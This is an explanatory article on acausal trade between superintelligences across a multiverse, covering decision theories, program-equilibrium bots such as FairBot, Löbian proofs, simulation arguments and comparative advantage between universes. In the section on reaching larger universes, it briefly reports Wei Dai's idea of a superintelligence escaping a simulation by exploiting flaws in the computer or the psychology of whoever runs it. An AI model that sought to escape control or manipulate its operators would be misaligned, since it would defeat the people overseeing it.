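# Could Superintelligences Find Partners for Acausal Trade across a Multiverse?

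## What is acausal trade, and what is claimed about superintelligences?

Acausal trade is a deal between agents with no causal contact, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Much of the writing about it is on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence.

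Suppose an agent in universe A wants as many triangles as possible, no matter where they are, and an agent in universe B wants the same for granite spheres. Granite is plentiful in A and scarce in B, while B is a good place for making triangles. If the two could talk, they would agree to make spheres in A and triangles in B. But no signal ever passes between the universes, so neither agent can make an offer, sign a contract or check on delivery. Each can still reason about the other, though. The agent in A can work out what kinds of agent probably live elsewhere, what they want, and how they would act if they were thinking about agents like itself. If it concludes that there is probably a sphere-lover who makes triangles if and only if triangle-lovers make spheres, it has a reason to start making spheres. The triangles in this example come from Aram Ebtekar, an AI researcher whose question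 on LessWrong in September 2025 prompted the claim about superintelligences.

Definitions differ slightly in what each agent must predict. In the LessWrong wiki article *Acausal Trade*, each agent predicts what the other wants and does it, possibly without any direct evidence that the other exists. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo, MichaelA and Gertler (2020) call it a "speculative form of cooperation" and emphasize predicting the other's decisions. A trader needs to predict both, because knowing that another agent wants spheres doesn't help without some idea of whether it would give something in return.

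A 2026 LessWrong post, *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, explains the same idea by comparison with ordinary trade, in which the parties meet to agree terms and later each checks that the other delivered. Many everyday trades lack one of these steps, and acausal trade lacks both. The post's example is a student of history who learns that an old civilisation paid charities when people left apples in particular places, guesses that its descendants still do, and leaves an apple. One commenter objected that this isn't fully acausal, since a descendant could come and look at the apple. Parties in different universes couldn't check on each other in this way.

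Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, draws a related distinction. An agent might face a copy of itself in the next room or in another universe. The two situations look alike until the decision is over, but only the copies in adjoining rooms will meet afterwards. Armstrong's simple method for breaking acausal trade worked on copies in different universes but failed on copies in adjoining rooms, and he reserved the phrase "fully acausal" for agents that will have no causal contact in the future. The claim about superintelligences concerns this kind of trade.

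### Four kinds of multiverse

"Multiverse" here means all the regions, quantum branches or universes that cannot causally affect one another. These are very different things to believe in, and they give a trader very different amounts of information. The physicist Max Tegmark sorted them into four levels. The essay *A Profusion Of Place* (2020) treats this scheme as useful but disputes most of what Tegmark builds on it.

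The most modest kind of multiverse is more of the same space. Because light travels at a finite speed and the universe is expanding, light from some regions will never reach us. These regions lie outside our light cone, the part of spacetime that we can affect or that can affect us. Physicists usually expect them to have the same laws as our region but a different arrangement of matter. To get a full multiverse from this, Tegmark assumes that space is infinite, matter fills it, and different regions began in different states. *A Profusion Of Place* calls the assumption of infinite space and matter premature.

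In Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own quantum branch of the world. Two branches share their history up to the split, so an agent in one knows a great deal about the other. Quantum theory also assigns a weight to each branch.

Some versions of cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded very rapidly, also predict universes with other laws. These are separate bubbles in which particles have different masses or forces have different strengths. Chemistry might not work in most of them.

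Tegmark's last level contains every mathematical structure, each existing as a universe. At this level, physics is no longer a guide to which universes count for more. Anyone adding up value across them needs a *measure*, a weight for each universe or agent, and can't get it from observation.

### The prisoner's dilemma without contact

The theory behind acausal trade grew out of a much smaller puzzle, in which two players in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect. They play once, cannot communicate, and care only about their own score.

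| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 3, the other gets 3 | You get 0, the other gets 5 |
| **You defect** | You get 5, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects. Nothing done in one room affects the other. Defecting gets the agent 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. So a CDT agent defects whatever it believes about its opponent, and two CDT agents get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

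An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. Its choice can be evidence about what the player in the other room does, particularly if the two think in much the same way. Suppose the other player has a probability *r* of making the same choice as the agent, whichever choice the agent makes. Cooperating then has an expected score of 3*r*, and defecting has one of *r* + 5(1 − *r*), or 5 − 4*r*. At *r* = 0.9, the scores are 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. At *r* = 0.5, its choice is no evidence about the other player's, the scores are 1.5 and 3, and it defects. The agent cooperates when *r* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

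Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories on which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. An LDT agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself because both players run the same procedure and so will make the same choice, scoring 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. It also cooperates with an opponent that isn't a copy but has accurately predicted its choice and will make the same one. Against someone who will cooperate no matter what, it defects and scores 5.

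EDT and LDT agree about the copy but disagree in other cases. Suppose a perfectly accurate and honest predictor writes to a homeowner: "I sent this because exactly one of two things is true. Either your house has termites, or you will pay me $1,000." Given the letter, paying would be evidence that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. An LDT agent refuses because its policy for responding to such letters doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

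Another standard case illustrates *updateless* agents, which follow the policy that looked best before they learned their own situation. A driver who can read faces perfectly finds someone dying in the desert, and will give them a lift only if they will pay $1,000 once in town. CDT and EDT agents would both keep the money in town, because the rescue would already be over. The driver can see this and leaves them in the desert. An updateless agent would pay, so the driver rescues it. Many versions of LDT are updateless, and the wiki article treats acausal trade as a special case of updateless decision theory.

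How far back an agent's updatelessness goes matters a good deal for trade. In *Acausal trade: Introduction* (2017), Armstrong rules out deals struck "before existence", so an agent has no obligation to serve goals it might have had if things had gone differently. Armstrong warns that without this restriction, acausal trade might turn into something else, with every agent maximising the same universal mixture of possible goals.

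Accounts of cooperation between agents who cannot communicate differ on how alike the agents must be. Douglas Hofstadter, who gave the name "superrationality" to cooperation between players who reason alike, illustrated it with a game for twenty people who cannot communicate. Anyone may ask for a billion-dollar prize, but it is awarded only if exactly one person asks. If all twenty reason identically, the best they can do is for each to ask with a probability of one in twenty, which produces a winner about 38 per cent of the time. Gary Drescher later built an ethical theory on similar reasoning, still for agents that are identical or at least similar. Acausal trade, as the wiki article presents it, does not require the traders to resemble each other, share any goals or even know that the other exists.

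LDT's implications for agents that are only partly alike are unsettled. In the 2025 thread, one commenter called multiverse trade a plain consequence of LDT. Ebtekar replied that the theory needs more detail before anyone can tell whether that is true, and gave the example of a universe that often clones you with mutations and makes you play prisoner's dilemmas against the imperfect copies. Ebtekar asked how much correlation the best version of LDT should assume between your policy and theirs.

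### The claim and where it came from

Ebtekar had heard that AI safety should take account of trades across Tegmark's multiverse. Ebtekar's post *Help me understand: how do multiverse acausal trades work?* (1 September 2025) asked whether there was anything in the idea. Asked which trades these were, one person in the thread said roughly that a friendly superintelligence might cooperate with agents elsewhere to spread human values, happiness and the absence of suffering, beyond its own universe. The same person added that this was perhaps hearsay.

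The post raised two objections. First, natural selection should eventually eliminate agents that spend resources on such trades. Second, for every universe that rewards an act, another rewards its opposite, and there is no objective way to say which should weigh more. Ebtekar later agreed that both objections are considerably weaker when the probabilities come from the physics of our own universe, as they do for quantum branches.

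The claim came further down, in an argument between two commenters. One had written that acausal trades almost certainly don't work, because there are more possible agents than a civilisation could examine. The other replied that a civilisation only has to find a suitable partner in the multiverse, not trade with all of it. This commenter called it implausible that "future human-aligned superintelligences with galaxies of computronium" would fail to "find any way to execute trade, given the incentives".

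A superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans, and it is aligned if it pursues what its makers' civilisation values. An aligned superintelligence's interest in trade therefore depends on those values, which in our case may or may not include concern for people and events in other universes. Computronium is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows, so "galaxies of computronium" are whole galaxies whose matter a civilisation has turned into computers.

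The commenter argued that survival gives us an incentive to trade. Humans have what philosophers call indexical preferences, meaning that they want their own experience to continue, as well as wanting there to be happy people somewhere. Our universe will probably end, perhaps in heat death, and an agent elsewhere could keep us going while giving up very little. That leaves a lot of room for a bargain with agents that have no such attachment to themselves. The commenter added that if our universe doesn't end, we effectively have infinite computing power and can search as much as we like.

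The commenter then tried to narrow the search. Each partner must be able to consider the other. Each must also want something the other can make, which favours universes with physics fairly close to ours. And a civilisation can concentrate on partners who are easy to please. In the commenter's example, an alien mind most wants a very precise molecular squiggle, which is nearly impossible to specify from outside, but it would be fairly satisfied with a large heap of granite spheres. Such preferences are called *concave*, which roughly means that the first approximation to what the agent wants is worth a lot to it, and further refinement is worth less and less.

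The sceptic was not persuaded, and replied that the whole objection had been about the "enormous hidden assumptions" in the word "finding", and that galaxies of computronium would not be nearly enough to carry out the search. The sceptic added that finding one partner would not be enough, because to learn whether a trade is worth making, a civilisation has to average its expected value over all the agents who might respond to it, including those who would respond badly.

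### Six premises

The two commenters were partly arguing about different things. Taken literally, the claim is modest, because a single small deal with one narrow class of partners would count as "any way" to trade. The sceptic was asking whether a civilisation could ever have good grounds to think a deal worth the resources it would use. A superintelligence that values its resources would presumably not trade without such grounds, so it is fair to apply this stricter standard. The claim then needs six premises to be true. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all six being true would be about 53 per cent. They are not really independent, because a civilisation that is good at predicting aliens is probably good at finding them too.

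1. *Other universes exist, and what happens in them matters to the agent.* People can part ways on either half. One of Ebtekar's commenters was content to treat regions beyond our light cone as real but would not take Tegmark's universe of all mathematical structures as given. On the caring half, the wiki article points out that people already mind about strangers they will never meet, about the long dead, and about an ancient artefact reported destroyed that may never have existed at all.

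2. *There are gains from trade.* Each side must be able to make something that the other values more than the other's own part of the bargain costs it. This is where the commenter's "incentives" come in. It also sets a floor on power, because a partner who can do nothing worthwhile for a superintelligence has nothing to offer it.

3. *A deal can hold without contact.* If the triangles in B will appear whether or not anyone in A makes spheres, the agent in A should save its granite. What the partner does has to depend, through prediction, on what the agent really does. A CDT agent doesn't count that sort of dependence as a reason to act, so this premise is also a premise about decision theory.

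4. *The agent can find partners with the computing it has.* "Finding" cannot mean locating, since there is no place to point a telescope. It means arriving, by reasoning alone, at a description of some agent or class of agents that is specific enough to act on and likely enough to be true of somebody. The galaxies of computronium are there to support this premise.

5. *The agent can predict those partners well enough, and they can predict it.* The wiki article lists several routes. An agent might know or guess its partner's source code, or recognise a mind built like its own. It might run a simulation. Or it might know only that the partner is a powerful optimiser with certain goals, and work out what the best algorithm for those goals would do. By any route the prediction has to run both ways, so A is modelling a B that is modelling A.

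6. *Bargaining succeeds.* Even two agents who have found and understood each other must settle on terms. There are many ways to divide a gain, each side will prefer some to others, and neither can send a counter-offer. They have to arrive separately at the same split, and neither may spoil it by holding out for more or by making threats.

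## How could a deal hold between agents that never interact?

Suppose that two agents in different universes, A and B, each have a complete and correct description of the other, including the program that makes the other's decisions. If each tries to predict the other by running that program, A's simulation of B contains a simulation of A, which contains another simulation of B, and so on without end, and neither agent ever reaches a decision.

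Game theorists study a simpler version of this problem. Two players each write a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. If neither player could do better by submitting a different program, the pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*, a term the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

One such program avoids the regress by simulating nothing. It cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. With the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots score 3 each, and a player who submits any other program against CliqueBot scores at most 1, because CliqueBot defects. Tennenholtz showed that programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each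 player at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. The outcome needn't be fair. For example, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates 60 per cent of the time. Their average scores would be 1.8 and 3.8, both higher than the 1 each would get from mutual defection.

But the arrangement fails if one copy of the code has a stray space or is written in another programming language. Civilisations that have never met won't produce identical text, so a deal between them has to depend on what the other program does.

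### Cooperating outright with a small probability

Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, found a way for programs to simulate each other without the regress. The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and does whatever the simulated opponent did.

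If ε is 0.01 and A and B both run this program, then in 99 cases out of 100, A's program starts a simulation of B's. The simulated B draws its own random number, and in 99 cases out of 100 it starts a simulation of A. The chain continues until some program in it gets the 1-in-100 outcome and cooperates. Each program above it then copies the one it simulated, so the real A cooperates. The real B runs a separate chain and also cooperates.

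The probability that the chain reaches *n* simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the program halts with probability 1. The expected number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or roughly 1/ε for small ε. When ε is 0.01, the expected number is 99, and the chance of needing 500 or more is below 1 per cent.

A player whose program always defects against this program meets cooperation only one time in a hundred, and so averages 5ε + (1 − ε), which is 1.04 instead of 3. Defecting occasionally doesn't raise the player's average either, as long as ε is at most 1/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a game in which defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5, and there the limit is 2/3. Only one of the two programs needs a positive ε.

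Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Here all the rounds except the last are simulated.

The method may never halt when a third party joins. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a program that simulates both of its opponents, each of which simulates both of theirs. The chain of simulations becomes a tree, and for small ε new branches appear faster than old ones end. At ε = 0.01, the process has only about a 1 per cent chance of ever halting.

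The solution is to control the random numbers. Each program receives a long list of them and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, and gives them all the same list with some of the first entries removed. All the branches of the simulation then end at the same point. If the programs also store their results instead of recomputing them, the running time grows only polynomially in 1/ε. If all the real players start with the same list, simulation can support essentially the same range of outcomes as Tennenholtz's exact matching.

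Agents in different universes don't have a common source of random numbers. The digits of π wouldn't work as a substitute, because a program that received the digits starting from the first would know that it wasn't a simulation and could defect safely.

Some deals fail without a shared list of random numbers. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates can take 10 gold pieces each. A pirate that defects gets 14, unless the other two both hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Each of the others runs simulations with its own random numbers, so one may detect the defection while the other doesn't. A pirate that defects three-quarters of the time can average more than 10.6 however the others try to punish it. Cooper and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no programs that rely purely on simulation can keep all three pirates cooperating.

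Ordinary trade faces fewer limits. If each player's score is a sum of separate contributions from the players, almost the full range of outcomes is possible again, with or without a common list. Swapping granite spheres for triangles meets this condition if each agent values the millionth sphere as much as the first. It nearly meets it even if each additional sphere is worth less than the last, provided the deal is small compared with what the agents already have.

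### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A program can also determine what its opponent will do by proving a theorem about the opponent instead of running it. Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and otherwise defects. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

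Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because of a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. They seem bound to defect, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about a version of this match, and all of them got it wrong at first.

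□*x* means "there is a proof of *x*". Löb's theorem is that if the axioms prove □*x* → *x* (if there is a proof of *x*, then *x* is true), they also prove *x*. The argument for two FairBots goes as follows.

1. Let *a* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *b* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. If there is a proof of *b*, the first FairBot will find it and cooperate, so □*b* → *a*. In the same way, □*a* → *b*. Both facts follow from the code, and the axioms can prove them.
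3. Anyone with a proof of "*a* and *b*" can extract a proof of each half. So if "*a* and *b*" has a proof, both halves are true.
4. This is the assumption that Löb's theorem needs, with "*a* and *b*" as *x*. So there is a proof that both cooperate, each FairBot finds the half it was looking for, and they do cooperate.

Löb's theorem seems to produce a conclusion from nothing. Its proof uses a sentence *s* that is equivalent to "if *s* has a proof, then *x*", written □*s* → *x*. Suppose *s* has a proof. Then □*s* → *x* has one too, and so does □*s*, because arithmetic can check a proof once it exists. Together these give a proof of *x*, and the theorem assumes that if *x* has a proof, then *x* is true. This establishes □*s* → *x*, which is equivalent to *s*. So *s* has a proof, and *x* follows.

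A lemma by James Payor can be used to prove cooperation without the self-referential sentence. It states that if the axioms prove □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, where □ means "it is provable that", then they prove *x*. If *x* is true, then so is □*x* → *x*, so a proof of *x* would yield a proof of □*x* → *x*. By the lemma's assumption, *x* would then be true. This proves □*x* → *x*, so the assumption applies again and gives *x*. To apply the lemma to cooperation, we let *x* be "everyone cooperates" and program each agent to cooperate if it can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true. The agents' code then guarantees the lemma's assumption.

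Whether two programs cooperate depends on which proofs they look for. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots with enough room for their searches will defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The logic treats "cooperate" and "defect" only as labels, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that exchanging the two labels throughout a pair of programs also exchanges them in the result. CupodBot is FairBot with the labels exchanged, so two CupodBots defect for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate. When CupodBot plays FairBot, CupodBot cooperates and FairBot defects.

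FairBot as described could search forever. Critch's bounded version considers only proofs of up to *k* symbols, and a 2019 journal article by Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for such searches. If *k* is too small, two of these programs find no proof and defect. If both limits are above some threshold, the programs cooperate, even if the limits differ. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized this theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. But nobody has a good figure for the threshold. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the Löbian proof must be than the proof of its assumption, and whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of the programs.

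FairBot and Oesterheld's program both cooperate with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally. In a trade, that means giving away granite for triangles that would have appeared anyway. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids some of this waste. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof needs slightly stronger axioms, because ordinary arithmetic can't rule out that its own axioms are contradictory, and from contradictory axioms FairBot could "prove" anything, including that the defector will cooperate.

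The test is still rough. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld says one really wants to ask whether the opponent would still cooperate if one defected. That is hard to define for a program that will in fact cooperate.

Civilisations that have never been in contact might well settle on different methods, but this needn't prevent cooperation. Oesterheld proved that FairBot, PrudentBot and the program with the small chance of cooperating outright all cooperate with one another, as long as PrudentBot tolerates that small chance in its test. The proof for FairBot against Oesterheld's program is short. If there is a proof that Oesterheld's program will cooperate, FairBot cooperates, and then Oesterheld's program does too, either by chance or by copying FairBot. Since this implication can itself be proved, Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of cooperation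 exists, so both programs cooperate.

### Are proofs cheaper than simulations?

Critch has since claimed that proofs are a much more efficient way for civilisations to reach acausal agreements than simulations. In nested simulations, each level has to wait for the one inside it, whereas a Löbian proof refers to itself and ends after a few lines. One reader argued that both methods probably have diminishing returns, so a civilisation would use some of each. Simulations also don't have to be nested, since a simulator can fill in the inner result from another source.

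Filan similarly complained about waste, since a smaller ε means that two of Oesterheld's programs run each other for longer before reaching a decision. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a program could analyse its opponent before running it. If it recognised another program of its own type, it could skip the exchange, because the chain would have to end in cooperation.

Critch's comparison is convincing for the regress itself, but it leaves out most of the computation involved. The Löbian argument can begin only after a program has proved how its opponent responds to proofs. For FairBot, that means reading a few lines of code. For a large neural network, Cooper and colleagues warn, it may be difficult or impossible, while simulation would still work. But 99 expected simulations may mean 99 runs of a superintelligence's full deliberations. Without Levine's missing bound, nobody can say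 which method takes less computation in general. Filan observes that in a world of proof-based programs, it helps to be easy to prove things about. A civilisation that wanted to trade could therefore make the proofs easier by keeping the part of itself that decides on trades simple.

### When an agent might itself be the simulation

Another advantage of simulation, which the same reader mentioned, is that it can influence CDT agents. A CDT agent doesn't care that someone far away has predicted its choice, but if it might itself be the simulation used to make that prediction, its choice may causally affect what the predictor does.

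Suppose B runs one simulation of A and copies what it does. A can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation, and gives a probability *p* to being the simulation. It wants spheres wherever they are, so it cares about the outcome of the real game in either case. Suppose also that A expects its other instance to cooperate. With the earlier payoffs, if A is the simulation, cooperating causes B to cooperate and raises the real A's score from 0 to 3. If A is the original, cooperating lowers its score from 5 to 3. So A cooperates when 3*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 40 per cent. If A expects its other instance to defect, cooperating gains 4 points if A is the simulation and loses 1 if it is the original, so A cooperates when *p* is above 20 per cent. A CDT agent with an even chance of being the simulation therefore cooperates in both cases.

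Cooper and colleagues' programs preserve this sort of doubt, because a simulated program has no information about how many levels of simulation are above it. Oesterheld takes the idea further in the interview with Filan. You would have a reason to cooperate even with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, and so is easy to exploit, if its designer might have picked it at random from a sequence of programs. The first program in the sequence cooperates unconditionally, and each later one simulates how you treat the program before it and cooperates only if you cooperated there.

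This route to cooperation gives an agent that cares only about its own experiences no reason to help its original, unless the simulator rewards it inside the simulation. If B follows CDT and is certain that it is real, it will defect after running the simulation and seeing A cooperate, since nothing it does now can affect A. So B will keep its side of the bargain only if it shares A's doubt about being real or has committed itself beforehand. And *p* will be high only if someone is running detailed simulations of A, which requires finding A first.

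### Do the simulations have to be perfect?

Curtis Heinen thinks trade by simulation is impossible. *Universes Out of Sync* (Heinen, 2022) responds to a 2018 blog post by Scott Alexander, a writer on science and philosophy. In the post, AIs throughout Tegmark's multiverse of mathematical structures simulate all the other universes, bargain with the AIs there and merge their values into something like a god.

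Heinen argues that acausal trade through perfect simulations is impossible because it requires an AI to observe its simulation. A perfect simulation would be qualitatively identical to a real universe, and real universes can't communicate with each other. On this argument, an AI therefore can't communicate with its own perfect simulation, and so can't observe it.

Isolation is a relation between two universes, not a quality of either one. Universe B is out of A's reach because no signal passes between them. A copy of B running on a computer in A is within reach, however exact it is, just as someone with an exact copy of a letter can read it even if the original is locked in a safe.

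Heinen adds that observing the simulation would change the host universe's course. But the host was always going to observe it, so a correct simulation of the host would include that. Perfect simulation does run into the regress again, because A's perfect simulation of B's entire universe would have to contain B's perfect simulation of A's, and two finite computers can't each hold a full copy of the other and everything around it. FairBot and Oesterheld's program avoid this problem because they only have to predict a decision.

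Heinen argues against relying on imperfect simulations because small errors would build up until a simulation and its universe were out of sync, and nobody could notice without observing that universe. A simple AI would also lag behind when simulating a more complex one. The traders would therefore need to agree on a limit on complexity, but they could do so only through acausal trade, whose possibility is in question.

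Exchanging spheres for triangles doesn't require the two universes to be synchronized, though. Neither side is waiting for a message, and A's simulation of B can take an hour or a million years as long as it gives the right answer. Small errors don't always grow, either. Anyone can predict that a calculator will show 4 for 2 + 2 without tracking its atoms, although errors would grow in a forecast of the weather on B's planet. Critch's theorem allows the two programs to have different ceilings on proof length, provided both are large enough, and each side can meet that minimum without consulting the other. Heinen is right, however, that A can never check its model against the real B, so a mistake about B's decision procedure would go uncorrected.

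Heinen also objects that Tegmark's multiverse assumes consciousness is mathematical, when we don't understand consciousness. The objection is relevant to Alexander's god, but trade between regions of ordinary space wouldn't depend on that assumption.

### Where the partner's code comes from

In the theorems about FairBot, Oesterheld's program and the rest, each program receives the other's code. A player who rewrites their program therefore causes the opponent's program to read something different, so even a CDT player has a reason to submit a cooperative program. No such causal link exists between universes, so A and B must each work out the other's code by reasoning alone.

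Duclaux and colleagues' work on partial information shows why this step matters. In their version of the game, a program receives only a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. If A could switch to a program that defects without changing the information B receives, B would respond as before and A would gain by switching. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always make undetectable changes of this kind, the only outcomes that are stable without randomising are those that were already stable in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. The extreme case is a player that learns nothing about its opponent, because it cannot detect any change.

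A deal can hold on these terms only if B's description of A would have been different had A been going to defect. Reading A's code would ensure this. Without the code, B can list possible programs, but the list will include both A's program and near-copies of it that defect at the last moment. The theorems determine how B should respond to each program, but B still has to work out which of them anyone is actually running.

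## What would each side gain?

Working out which programs are running in other universes would take a lot of computing. A civilisation would do it only if it expected the trades to be worth more than the search. The phrase "given the incentives" in the claim about superintelligences refers to this condition. The commenter who wrote it was thinking mainly of survival as the incentive. Other writers expect larger gains from trade between universes that are good at making different things.

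### Comparative advantage between universes

*Universes can specialize*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, argues that a civilisation should mostly make whatever its universe is best suited to making, even if it has no use for the product. In return, civilisations in other universes that want the product would make what this one wants.

Suppose a unit of resources can become 10 diamonds or 1 widget in universe A, and 1 diamond or 10 widgets in universe B. The agent in A wants widgets, the agent in B wants diamonds, and neither cares which universe the goods are in. Each has 100 units of resources.

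| | B makes widgets | B makes diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes diamonds** | 1,000 widgets, 1,000 diamonds | 0 widgets, 1,100 diamonds |
| **A makes widgets** | 1,100 widgets, 0 diamonds | 100 widgets, 100 diamonds |

If the agents serve each other, each gets ten times as much as it would if both served themselves. But whatever the agent in B does, the agent in A ends up with 100 more widgets by making its own, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

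Both agents can gain even if B is no better than A at making anything. Suppose a unit of resources in B makes only 1 widget or a tenth of a diamond. Without trade, the agents would have 100 widgets and 10 diamonds. If B makes only widgets and A divides its resources equally, they have 150 widgets and 500 diamonds. Both gain because making a widget in B still means giving up far fewer diamonds than making one in A.

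In the first example, A gives up 1 widget to make 10 diamonds, while B would have to give up 100 widgets to make them. Trading the 10 diamonds for any number of widgets between 1 and 100 therefore leaves both agents better off, though they still have to settle on a number. If agents like A in many universes are looking for the few like B, competition pushes that number towards 1, and A gains almost nothing.

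The post illustrates this with a QR code. Suppose that Alice, in another universe, would give up a galaxy for a particular QR code to exist in ours, and that the code takes almost no resources to make. Whoever makes it still can't expect a galaxy, because others in our universe could make it too. Alice can work out what each of them would accept and reward the one that asks for least. The suppliers can predict this, so they ask for about as much as the code takes to make, and Alice keeps nearly all the gain. A superintelligence that controlled its whole universe would have no local rivals and could hold out for more. But if Alice didn't care which universe the code was in, the superintelligence would have rivals in other universes. Granite spheres would be a poor export if rock is common in the multiverse, because many others could make them too.

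Comparative advantage doesn't always lead to trade, because agents can have a comparative advantage in serving their own goals. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, living in separate universes with 100 tons of steel each. If both can make either product equally well, every ton that one uses for the other's product is a ton lost to their own, so neither can gain from trade. If they become more efficient with practice, they should specialise, but each can specialise in the product they already want. The queen also knows exactly which paperclips she likes, but can only guess which staples the king likes. Evolution might also make agents better at serving their own goals, since creatures often come to want things that their surroundings provide.

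Oesterheld nevertheless expects situations like the monarchs' to be rare, because most resources are better suited to some goals than others, and many goals are compatible. For example, the citizens of a society can be both happy and virtuous. *Universes can specialize* gives less weight to such compromise goods than to specialisation. Emery Cooper, one of the researchers who studied simulation-based programs, told the post's author that compromise goods would probably matter a great deal, because many values concern groups of complex minds, so the resources spent making those minds could serve several values at once. Cooper also found it plausible that universes with different laws of physics should specialise heavily.

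### Surviving the end of a universe

The commenter's survival incentive is also a case of comparative advantage, because a longer-lived universe can supply time that ours can't. Suppose hosting our civilisation would take a billionth of a partner's resources, and the partner wants as many spheres as possible. The partner gains from hosting us if we make more spheres than it could have made with that billionth. We might be willing to make far more than that, since we can't get the extra time in our own universe.

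But this counts only the resources needed to run us. The partner would first have to reconstruct our minds as they were at the end, without receiving any record of them. An agent can make spheres for someone knowing only that they like spheres, but to continue someone's life it needs an enormous amount of detail about that person. It might have to simulate much of their universe's history to get that detail.

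Whether the reconstruction would be a continuation depends on what survival requires. The deal would offer nothing to someone who thinks a later self must be causally connected to an earlier one, because the universes are not causally connected. Someone who thinks the right memories and character are enough could gain a great deal.

### Reaching far larger universes

Other universes may have vastly more resources than ours. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (Wei Dai, 2018) proposes that a superintelligence descended from us use some of our universe's resources to look for larger universes that our decisions can affect. One of these universes might contain a computer that is simulating us. We might escape by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it, or they might release us out of kindness or because they want company. Our decisions could also affect larger universes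 where no one simulates us step by step, if superintelligences there can reason about what we will do.

Trade with a larger universe would have narrower limits than exploiting a flaw in a computer, which isn't trade. A partner won't give more for our goods than it would use to make them itself. In the example with 10 diamonds for 1 widget, A can never get more than 100 times what it could have made alone, even if B has a trillion times its resources. The limit comes from the difference between the two universes in how much of one good they must give up to make the other. Different physics might make that difference enormous, but B's size doesn't help A unless B wants something that only A can provide.

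Dai isn't sure whether the proposal is a version of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a few dollars and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest seems to justify paying. Dai recommends that we first become competent enough at philosophy to find out whether we should pay.

Dai's earlier post *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014) considers a different trade, between delegates for different moral theories. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed a "moral parliament" of such delegates as a way of acting under moral uncertainty. Delegates for total utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, would want to give up votes in universes with little computing capacity in exchange for votes in universes with more. If our universe is one of those with less, utilitarians here should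 then act as if they had already traded away some of their influence. Access to larger universes could therefore be a reason to do less with our own. But the delegates would have to agree before learning which universe they were in, and Armstrong's restriction on trade before existence would rule out such a deal.

### Caring about places one will never see

An agent that cares only about its own surroundings can't benefit from any of these trades. Oesterheld's example is a species called the Namuhs, who have advanced decision theory but care only about other Namuhs, and don't count simulated ones. Namuhs couldn't exist under our physics, so we can't make anything they value.

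Most agents' concerns are probably less narrow. FRI, the Foundational Research Institute, argued that suffering is bad for whoever experiences it, wherever they are, even in worlds from which we can never receive information. In the discussion of Ebtekar's question, someone pointed out that we could send a spaceship over a cosmic horizon and still care what happened to it. This shows that we can care about something after losing contact with it, but we would know that the ship existed and that we had sent it, and we have no such connection to the inhabitants of another universe.

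People's behaviour suggests that concern weakens with distance. Oesterheld notes that most people in rich countries would rescue a child from a nearby pond but give relatively little to charity, and prefer local causes when they do give. One reader of *Universes can specialize* didn't see how anyone could benefit from goods they could never receive, since division of labour on Earth depends on moving the goods. The author agreed that the argument requires people to care about goods in other universes, but expected that many would.

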